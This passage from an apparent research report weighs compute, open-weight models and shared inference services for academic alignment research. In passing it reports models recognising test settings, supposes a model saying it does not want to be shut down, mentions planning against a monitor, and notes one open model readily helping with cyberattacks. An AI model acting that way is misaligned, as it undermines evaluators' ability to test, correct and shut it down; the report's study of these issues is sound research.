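If their project's budget doubled, about 52 per cent of respondents to CSET's survey would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first spend the money on data. CSET merged two answers to get the 52 per cent, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, but at least one of them must have drawn 26 per cent or more, which is more than compute drew. Respondents also rated what mattered to the success of their most significant recent project. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or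 extremely important to 90 per cent, and large amounts of compute to 52 per cent. These ratings are weak evidence of scarcity, because an input can be both vital and plentiful.

Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason. Studies of published papers can miss this effect, because readers cannot see the experiments that researchers cut.

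Heavy users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, especially those at universities. Gelles and colleagues therefore warned governments that if heavy users are the keenest to apply for a new public machine, a programme open to everyone could widen the gap between them and other researchers. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These figures fit the warning but don't prove it, because those universities also do much of the country's research and would have a large share under any system.

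Many respondents favored public compute. When CSET offered a list of five kinds of government help, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose compute and 238 chose data. Grants may have come first because researchers can spend them on whatever they lack, including GPUs.

The survey's main weakness today is that CSET finished it months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few academics worked on large language models. Micah Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, wrote in an opinion article that policy should serve the whole field and not just a few "important but anomalous" language models. But papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, rose from 2 per cent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and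 colleagues, 2025). Most of the alignment research described so far concerns this kind of model, so its needs probably resemble those of the worried minority in CSET's survey more than those of the average respondent.

### Four GPUs for a few days

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics in April 2024 how much compute they could use for a single project. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, and 50 people at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or between eight and sixteen for days. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower.

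Each respondent accounts for two percentage points, so the percentages are rough. People who are short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. Yet Allen and Taufer still cited the four-GPU figure in November 2026, which suggests there is little newer information.

The number of GPUs is only part of the problem. Survey respondents reported that in 41 per cent of cases their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines. Researchers there cannot work on a model too big for a single machine, however long they wait.

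Academia could be short of GPUs and even shorter of people, and the same paper contains evidence that people can partly make up for missing hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academics would need to train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, from scratch. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With default software settings, four A100 GPUs would need 41 days. The team then tested combinations of techniques for saving time and memory, and found one that cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. For this job, configuring the software well saved more time than doubling the number of GPUs would have, but a group without a good engineer might have concluded that it needed a bigger cluster.

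### Compute and citations

Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract hardware details from 5,889 accepted foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024. They also surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

Institutions with more total processing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations per paper. GPU count alone was only modestly correlated with citations, probably because old and new chips count equally. At the one conference that releases its rejected papers, rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the amounts used by the two groups overlapped almost completely.

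Records of compute use are poor. Only about 17 per cent of the papers stated how many GPUs the authors had used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with what the lead author told them, and in 65 cases the author had used more than the paper reported. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the paper. Published figures therefore understate the compute a funder would have to pay for, which includes failed runs.

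In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading language research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 5,360 named both the type and the number of GPUs used. They measured each of these papers' computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's maximum speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total computing power each year, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

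After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, they found that ten times as much computing power went with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile within its field. Adding a paper's hardware to the model increased the share of variation in citations it could explain by less than half a percentage point. When they ranked papers differently, the 3.5-point rise shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

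These results support the paper's cautious title, but they do not show that compute is nearly useless. Chen and colleagues could measure only the largest set of GPUs mentioned in each paper, not how long the researchers used it, so eight GPUs running for an afternoon count the same as eight running for three months. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

### Why these findings do not contradict each other

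All three recent studies give a typical figure of about four GPUs. The typical academic in Khandelwal's study had four, the median paper in Hao's used four, and the median paper in Chen's data for 2025 reported almost exactly the maximum speed of four A100s. Four GPUs may be enough for most good research, or researchers may plan projects to fit the four they have. Counting the GPUs in published papers cannot show which is true, because the count would be the same either way.

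There is some evidence for the second. One of CSET's respondents wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern across the field. Academic-only teams wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics where abstracts used more words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Academics were moving towards questions that need less compute and towards models that companies had already trained. The study cannot show how many of them would have preferred other topics.

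If researchers choose questions this way, they can honestly report that compute rarely stops them, because they gave up the questions that need a lot of it before planning a project. London Economics' finding that Britain's early public computing capacity met demand has the same limitation, since people who have never had a large machine may not think of applying for one.

Citations also miss papers that were never written. Chen and colleagues also ranked each paper against others on the same topic, which is a fair way to compare papers but misses one of the main benefits compute can have. If a new cluster lets a group move from a small question to a more important one, the ranking compares its new papers only with others on the new topic, so it doesn't count the benefit of the move.

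Other differences between groups can make compute look more useful than it is. Well-equipped groups often have famous professors, more engineers and industry partners, all of which attract citations. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for factors such as authors' and institutions' past citations, using a slightly smaller sample, the link between compute and citations fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points. They could not adjust for qualities that publication records don't capture, such as a supervisor's judgement about which problems matter.

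Comparing whole universities makes it very hard to separate the effect of computing from the effect of people. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, combined up to 25 years of records from each of five US research universities. An extra 100 teraflops of computing capacity (100 trillion calculations a second) was associated with about 20 more publications a year. An extra US$100,000 in pay for the staff who run the machines was associated with about 137 more, which is too many to be the effect of hiring one systems engineer. A growing university hires professors, buys computers and takes on support staff at the same time, and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

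### When an outside rule decides who gets compute

Better evidence comes from cases where researchers got more or less compute for reasons unrelated to their ability. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found one in XSEDE, a programme that shared NSF-funded supercomputers among US researchers until 2022. A committee judged how much computing time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Administrators then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply. Two equally good projects could therefore face different cuts if one applied in a busier quarter.

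The average project in the sample of 711 got 90 per cent of the computing time the committee had recommended. Receiving ten percentage points more led to about 15 per cent more papers, or roughly one extra paper for a typical project. Researchers with more computing time also wrote about newer and less popular topics, and their papers covered a wider range of subjects. Those papers got fewer citations, though they appeared in journals of the same standard. This helps to explain the weak link in the language-research data. If spare compute encourages people to work on unfashionable questions, a funder who judges the programme by citations could overlook that benefit and conclude that the programme had failed.

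The size of the effect is somewhat doubtful. Going from 90 to 100 per cent of the recommended time adds 11 per cent more compute, so papers would have risen by a larger percentage (15 per cent) than compute did. The sample also leaves out about a third of the projects, mostly because Boudou and McKeon found no papers from them. The largest fields were materials research and biophysics. Because the rule rationed only computer time, the study cannot show whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on salaries.

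The spread of early computers suggests that compute helps research most in subjects that rely heavily on calculation. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) studied the arrival of the first computers at 184 US universities between 1950 and 1970. They compared universities that had a computer with those still waiting for one, and subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation with subjects that had not. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31 per cent in the subfields that had depended most on calculation and 17 per cent in those that had depended least. Citations per paper rose by 51 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second.

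Compute brought large, quick gains where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate, as in weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate the weather in 1922, but nobody could do the sums fast enough to be useful until digital computers arrived. In the same study, a simple comparison would have been misleading, because the researchers who took up computers had 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not.

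### What carries over to alignment research

Some alignment problems are like Richardson's, in that researchers know the method but lack the computing power. Heidari and colleagues knew how to steer the two models they left out. Researchers also know how to train sparse autoencoders on larger models, and mainly need the machines and storage to do it. Other problems still need new ideas. Researchers do not know what would count as good evidence that a model intends to deceive its users, or how to write a test that the model cannot recognise, and more GPUs will not solve either problem.

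Whether four GPUs are enough depends on the task. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a better setup than many academics have, hold 320 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per weight, and after leaving some room for working memory, that is enough to run, probe or steer a model with somewhat fewer than 160 billion weights. All six models that Heidari and colleagues studied would fit, but the largest Llama, at 810 gigabytes, would not.

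Retraining takes much more memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the same four GPUs can hold a model with at most 20 billion weights. Retraining every weight of a 27-billion-weight model, the size Donnelly and colleagues used, would take at least six GPUs. A typical academic group therefore has enough memory to probe and steer medium-sized models, but needs more GPU hours. It needs a bigger machine to retrain those models or to do any work on the largest open-weight ones.

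Hao and colleagues found that only papers on pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than other papers. Work on later training stages or on running finished models used fewer, and most alignment research is of these two kinds. This gives mild support to funding people first. But the finding covers only completed projects, and researchers may have avoided projects that needed more GPUs than they had.

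Evaluation researchers may not need their own GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that a study run entirely through an API uses a company's computers but reports no hardware, so it is largely missing from their data. They expect future inequality among researchers to depend increasingly on access to models, budgets for using them and openness from the companies that run them. CSET asked people whether a lack of talent, data or compute had stopped their projects, but did not list a lack of permission as a choice. Yet most of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees chose their projects based on their access to models.

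In the surveys, "talent" also covers very different jobs. CSET's respondents wanted programmers and engineers as well as researchers, and the time saved in training Pythia came from engineering. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, warn that universities which move to the cloud and cut support staff may shift that work to lab members with no training in it. A funder who responds to a talent shortage in alignment research only with professorships and doctoral places could miss a more immediate shortage of engineers and technical support staff.

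### A study that would settle it

A funder could learn much more by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for an award. Suppose reviewers score each proposal out of ten and the programme gives computing time to everyone with at least seven. A project that scored 7.1 is probably about as good as one that scored 6.9. If only the higher-scoring one gets the time, later differences between the two groups should mostly be due to compute:

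effect = average result just above the cut-off − average result just below it

This works only if the scores decide who gets the award. Reviewers who know the cut-off may raise a favourite's score above it, and a committee may later fund a project that fell below it. The analyst would also have to check whether unsuccessful applicants found GPUs elsewhere, because that would make the award look less valuable than it was.

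Before the decision, each applicant could submit two short plans, one for the machines the team already has and one for the machines it is requesting. Comparing the plans would show some of the questions that applicants give up for lack of compute, but not those given up by researchers who don't apply. Two years after the decision, experts who don't know which teams won could judge which experiments each team had carried out and how much it had learned from them, since citations would be a poor measure of the result. The experts could also record the size of the models studied and whether other groups had used the team's tools.

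The main practical difficulty is the small sample. NAIRR's first round produced only 15 near misses, projects that reviewers approved but the programme could not support. With 15 projects in each group, an analyst could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation or more, which is the difference between an average project and one better than 84 per cent of the rest. Detecting an effect a third as large would take about 140 projects in each group, so funders would have to combine data from several rounds or countries.

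Canada's annual competition for time on its national machines might be large enough to study. The machines serve more than 20,000 researchers, according to the Alliance Federation (2025), which runs them with regional partners. If applicants' scores decide who gets GPUs, the cut-off method would work. If administrators instead reduce everyone's request, Boudou and McKeon's approach would suit the data better. Either way, the analyst would need to identify the AI projects and, if there were enough of them, the alignment projects.

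Even a perfect cut-off study of compute would not show what the same money could have done as salaries. A funder could test this by holding a lottery among applicants whose scores are almost tied. Some would get US$120,000 for an engineer, some 40,000 GPU-hours (worth the same at US$3 each), some both and some neither. Each group's gains would be measured against the teams that got neither. If the teams with both gained more than the engineer-only and compute-only teams' gains added together, each resource would be making the other more useful, and funders should fund them together. The results would also give funders figures for dividing a fixed budget between people and compute, which they now have to guess.

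The Alignment Project is well placed to try this because it already funds both people and compute, and it turned away 41 shortlisted teams in its first round.

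## Can open-weight models stand in for closed frontier models?

University researchers can run a frontier-scale model on a public supercomputer only if its developer has released the weights. Their findings are most useful if they also hold for the closed models that most people use. The value of public compute for alignment research therefore depends on whether the best open-weight models fit on machines academics can access, and how closely those models resemble closed ones.

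### How much memory a large open model needs

The French company Mistral released a model with one trillion weights in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes:

GPUs needed = 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, rounded up to 13

Thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs leave only 40 gigabytes for working memory, which includes the model's record of every token it has read so far. Two servers with eight of these GPUs each would leave 280 gigabytes.

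The leading open-weight model is nearly three times as big. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, the same as its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3 in a compact format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight.

| Model and storage | Memory for weights | 80 GB GPUs needed | GPUs in full servers of eight |
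|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights, two bytes each | 810 GB | 11 | 16 |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 20 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 at one byte per weight | 2,800 GB | 35 | 40 |
| Kimi K3, retrained by the standard method (16 bytes per weight) | 44,800 GB | 560 | 560 |

Running Kimi K3 takes less computing than its size suggests. In almost every layer, the model sends each token through only 16 of 896 small networks, known as experts, plus two that every token uses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page states that 104 billion weights are active for each token, about a quarter of the number in the largest Llama. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. A researcher testing one prompt therefore still needs 24 GPUs and leaves most of their capacity unused.

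Saving the model's internal activity takes little space if the researcher saves only the tokens they need. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and represents each token at each layer as 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, a token takes about 14 kilobytes per layer, or 1.3 megabytes across all layers. Saving every token of 1,000 prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, would take 1.3 terabytes, almost as much as the weights. A probe often needs only the last token of each prompt, which would take 1.3 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. Also recording the activity inside the experts would take several times more space.

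A typical academic with four GPUs cannot run Kimi K3, but someone with a modest share of a national supercomputer can. The UK's Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would keep it running on 24 GPUs for about 17 days. Retraining all its weights is much harder because it takes 560 GPUs, about a tenth of Isambard-AI. The largest Innovator award, 150,000 GPU-hours, would last 11 days at that scale.

### One running model for many researchers

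A large model takes up a lot of memory even when nobody is using it, so it makes sense for many researchers to share one copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, does this for interpretability research. NDIF lets each user read and change the model's activations, whereas commercial services, which also share one model among many customers, return only its outputs.

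Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how researchers can run experiments on a model hosted on NDIF's server. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use. NNsight turns the code into a list of steps, such as "read the activations at layer 16" or "set these three numbers to 10", and sends the list to NDIF. The server already has the model in memory. It carries out the steps at the right points while the model processes the prompt, then sends back only the results the researcher asked to save. Her changes don't affect anyone else's requests.

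In one example, a few lines of code set three numbers in the middle of an 8-billion-weight Llama model while it completes the phrase "The truth is the", and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The same code would run on a much larger model, so a student can develop a method on a small model at her desk and then try it on a large one without learning to manage a cluster.

Users can share a model safely because they send a description of their steps rather than a program that could do anything to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs researchers' code directly and so needs a separate copy of the model for each researcher. They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's machine for editing and back, and it was much slower for experiments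 that changed them.

NDIF's main advantage over an ordinary supercomputer was that users did not have to load the model. In tests on models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights, loading time on the supercomputer rose almost in proportion to model size. NDIF added a small, roughly constant delay for sending each experiment over the internet, but was faster overall for models with 3 billion weights or more. The team measured single experiments, so these results don't include the time users would spend in a queue on a busy service.

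Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each. About 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, even though much better open models were available by then. The team suggests that engineering difficulties are part of the reason, though some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand.

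NSF announced a US$9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a four-year term from May 2024 and US$6.2 million committed by August 2025. The service is free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers elsewhere can install the software on their own machines.

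NDIF's undated page *Cracking open AI's black box* lists two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, that are always ready. Two larger models, the 405-billion-weight Llama and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, are on standby. Another page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, adds some smaller language models and an image generator. All of these are well behind the open models of late 2026, partly because of NDIF's hardware. Its biggest server has eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The total of 1,128 gigabytes is enough for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, but not for Kimi K3.

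It is hard to tell how many people use the service. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and more than 1,200 members of its online chat group, but some of the papers used only the software, and anyone can join the chat group. In its two-year review of NAIRR, NSF described what NDIF would let researchers do but reported no findings from it. There is good evidence that sharing a model works technically, but little evidence of what it has contributed to alignment research.

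Keeping a current model available would not cost much by the standards of national programmes. At US$3 per GPU-hour, running 24 H100s all year would cost about US$630,000, a little over a quarter of NDIF's average annual grant. If 100 research groups shared them, that would be about US$6,300 per group. Probing and steering would suit this arrangement best, because each experiment uses the model only briefly. Retraining would still require separate machines.

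### How far open models trail closed ones

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tested models on simulated company networks. One of these networks requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

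The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used few networks and because poor planning, as well as poor hacking skills, may cause a model to stall there. AISI also did little to adapt its tests to the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

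A few months later the gap looked larger. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at writing working attacks. AISI had warned that closed models had made a large jump in April 2026 and that open models might not quickly match it.

Open models are closer to closed ones on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because time had passed. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not shrunk steadily, since the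 largest Llama was only 71 days behind in 2024.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures similar to the other estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months, and Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is 4.4 months. All these estimates leave out models that companies use internally before release. If the greatest risks come from those models, as Apollo Research argues, then open models trail the riskiest models by more than the published gap.

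The gap in ability between open and closed models can be misleading for alignment research. Benchmarks measure ability, but honesty, refusals and behaviour under testing also depend on what the developer rewarded during training, which can differ greatly between models with the same score. These behaviours can also change within months at one company. Opus 4.6 came out only three months after Opus 4.5, yet it identified test settings almost four times as often in AISI's earlier comparison. Someone who studied an open model as capable as Opus 4.5 could have badly underestimated how often Opus 4.6 would recognise a test.

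An open model from a less careful developer might also deceive users more often than any closed one. Researchers cannot settle this by comparing benchmark scores, so they have to compare the behaviour itself.

### When models give the same answers for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another by comparing eleven models: four from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All the researchers work at Meta, which develops Llama and has an interest in showing that open models are useful for studying closed ones. Their main results go against that interest, which makes the results somewhat more convincing.

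Most of the analysis uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the team used token probabilities to work out how strongly a model favoured one answer:

*ℓ* = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the change:

Δ*ℓ* = *ℓ*(full prompt) − *ℓ*(prompt without the sentence)

Suppose one sentence in a passage about a bridge says that drivers pay a toll, and two models are asked whether the bridge is free. If deleting that sentence moves the first model from a confident "no" to uncertainty, the model was relying on it. The second model might also answer "no" but hardly change when the sentence is deleted, because it relied on something else in the passage or on what it learned in training.

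The team made these comparisons at three levels: the models' predictions, the sentences behind those predictions (called attributions), and the models' internal responses. They also used a cross-level measure of how well one model's internal responses predict another's attributions. Each score is an *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line relationship with the other's. Scores range from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one.

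| Level | What the team compared | Median score on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How strongly each model favours "yes" or "no" | 0.718 |
| Attribution | How much deleting each sentence changes the answer | 0.451 |
| Internal: attention | Which parts of the prompt each model draws on | 0.904 |
| Internal: size | How much deleting a sentence changes the final activations | 0.843 |
| Internal: direction | How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.201 |
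| Cross-level | Whether one model's attention predicts another's attributions | 0.002 |

Models that gave the same answers therefore often differed in which parts of the text influenced those answers. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the attribution score fell to 0.168, while the prediction score stayed at 0.719. Across all datasets and settings, pairs of models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

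The attention result is a reason to be cautious about relying on similar-looking internals. Attention controls how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. Its patterns were very similar across the open models, but they were almost useless for identifying which sentences affected the answer. In this case, deleting sentences through an API was more informative than looking inside a different model.

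However, part of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons comes from how the team calculated it. On yes-or-no questions, two competent models will score well on prediction because both usually get the answer right. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", the prediction score fell to 0.498, close to the attribution score of 0.428. Among "yes" questions that both models got right, attribution agreement was higher, at 0.559 against 0.214. So matching answers are poor evidence of matching reasons, but the results don't establish that models nearly always have different reasons.

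The open models were also more useful in some cases than the averages suggest. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time in the third of prompts where its own answer depended most on a single sentence. On those prompts, chance would have scored 29 per cent and a simple rule based on shared words scored 63 per cent. In the other prompts, Qwen was right 47 per cent of the time. A researcher can identify the promising cases from the open model alone, so she could use it to decide which experiments are worth paying for on the closed one.

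The study covers only questions with a few fixed answers, not the long, open-ended tasks in which deception or sabotage might appear. Deleting a sentence shows which part of the prompt mattered, but not how the model used it. The closed models were old by the time of the study, and the team had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because their APIs don't return token probabilities. The internal comparisons cover only five models, with at most 14 billion weights. Even at Meta, the team used hosted versions of the 70-billion-weight Llamas because it lacked the compute to run them itself.

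The study also did not test steering, sparse autoencoders or any behaviour related to alignment. Its low score for direction is still a reason to be cautious about steering. If two models move in different directions in response to the same change, a method that works on one may need rebuilding for the other. The study recommends checking a stand-in on the behaviour in question before drawing conclusions from it. For test awareness, a researcher could reword the same prompts for both models and see whether their replies shift in the same way. If they do, a mechanism she finds in the open model is at least a reasonable hypothesis about the closed one.

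### What open weights offer and what they lack

Researchers can retrain an open-weight model towards any objective, as Donnelly and colleagues did, while a developer's fine-tuning service allows only some kinds of retraining. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Experimenters therefore also need to train a comparison model on neutral data, or they may mistake a side effect for their result.

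Open weights also last, so another group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model ten years later. AISI cites this as a benefit of open weights and uses open-weight models in some of its own safety research.

Open models can save evaluators money too. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about US$85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, US$46 with GLM-5.2 and US$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An academic could repeat an experiment 70 times on DeepSeek's model for the price of one run on Opus. Open models are therefore good for developing a test, even if the researcher ultimately wants to run it on a closed model.

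Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account it asks for. Researchers can see what such a model does internally but cannot trace where a behaviour came from.

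Open models also lack the safety training, filters and monitoring that developers of closed models apply to their own products. An experiment on Kimi can show whether a lie detector works on a model that researchers have trained to lie, but not whether Anthropic's training made Claude honest or only better at appearing honest. Open models are thus much better for developing and checking methods than for judging a particular closed model, and researchers cannot use them to study abilities that have appeared only in the newest closed models.

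Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake, because the research can make people safer even if none of it carries over to Claude or ChatGPT. Many companies build products on the same few open models, so a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot fix these copies of the model centrally, because each user has to choose to install an update.

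### Models built with public money

Governments can fill some of the gaps by paying for models that come with their full training history. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed the model and released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

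The Olmo models, which Heidari and colleagues used to trace how test awareness develops during training, come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded its launch, and it now also receives public money. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia committed US$152 million to Ai2's work on open models for science, about seventeen times NDIF's grant. The largest Olmo 3 model, released that November, has 32 billion weights.

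Researchers can investigate the causes of a model's behaviour if they have its training data. Suppose an Olmo model writes that it does not want to be shut down. A researcher could search its training data for stories about machines that resist being switched off, remove them, repeat a late stage of training and see whether the behaviour disappears. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, and Kimi's weights alone are not enough either.

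The models are also small enough for universities. At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, while the largest Olmo 3 needs 64 gigabytes and fits on one. Retraining by the standard method would take 14 GPUs for Apertus and 7 for Olmo. But their small size is their main weakness as stand-ins. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus, and some of the behaviours that most worry alignment researchers, such as long-term planning against a monitor, may appear only in much more capable models.

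A government that wanted a fully documented model close to the frontier would have to spend far more, and keep spending as frontier models improved. A cheaper option is to pay developers of existing open models to release more of their training data and intermediate versions. Researchers studying how a behaviour arises could find these more useful than a model that scores a few points higher on a benchmark.

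### The misuse objection

Critics of open weights argue that the same freedoms help criminals. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't see who is using it or take it back. The safeguards may be weak to begin with. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 complied without resistance when testers asked for help with cyberattacks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release weights only when they have good evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

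Defenders reply that open weights also help security teams and independent researchers, and that the largest models are hard to misuse because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing and skill. Tse and colleagues make this second argument in their framework, but three of them work at Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, so they have a stake in the answer. The computing requirement is not very reassuring, because at US$3 per GPU-hour, the 24 GPUs that Kimi K3 needs cost US$72 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The skill required is probably a greater obstacle, but AI systems are reducing it.

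The objection is a limited concern for most research funders, because paying someone to study weights that are already public gives criminals nothing new. It matters much more to a government that plans to build and release its own powerful model.

Developers can also remove dangerous material before they train a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If this worked, the model is safer to publish but a worse stand-in for evaluators who want to estimate how well closed models can hack.

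## Can researchers rely on access that companies and governments control?

Researchers can keep an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, but they can use a closed model only while its developer provides access. In 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use some closed models. A project can fail if access ends early, if the researcher's university has not approved the tool, or if the developer can hold back the results.

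### From an award to a working experiment

Companies count the accounts and credits they hand out, but some recipients cannot use them straight away. Universities have their own rules on data, contracts, security and student involvement, which a company's approval does not satisfy. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it for the planned research.

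Lavinda, a chemist, reviewed the public pages of 15 schemes that offer academics models, credits or computing power, as of 19 September 2026. She excluded three because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages did not mention AI. Of the remaining ten, AI companies ran six, universities or consortia ran three, and the US government ran one, NAIRR.

She expected to find hidden conditions that only a university could meet, but found just three across all ten schemes. Nine of the schemes stated who could apply, but far fewer explained what would happen after the award.

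| What the public pages left out | Schemes, out of ten | Agreement between the two codings (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 | 1.00 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 | 0.49 |
| Who is liable for how the team uses the access | 5 or 7 | 0.36 |
| A clear route from award to use without further action by the university | 8 or 9 | 0.28 |

Lavinda coded the pages twice with the help of AI models, and neither pass had access to the other's answers. Kappa (κ) measures how far two codings agree beyond what chance would produce:

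κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the last row, the two passes agreed on five schemes out of ten, where about three would be expected by chance. That row also counts unclear wording together with real obstacles. Only one pass identified a definite obstacle, and in only one scheme, so the figure of eight or nine is weak evidence that universities block access.

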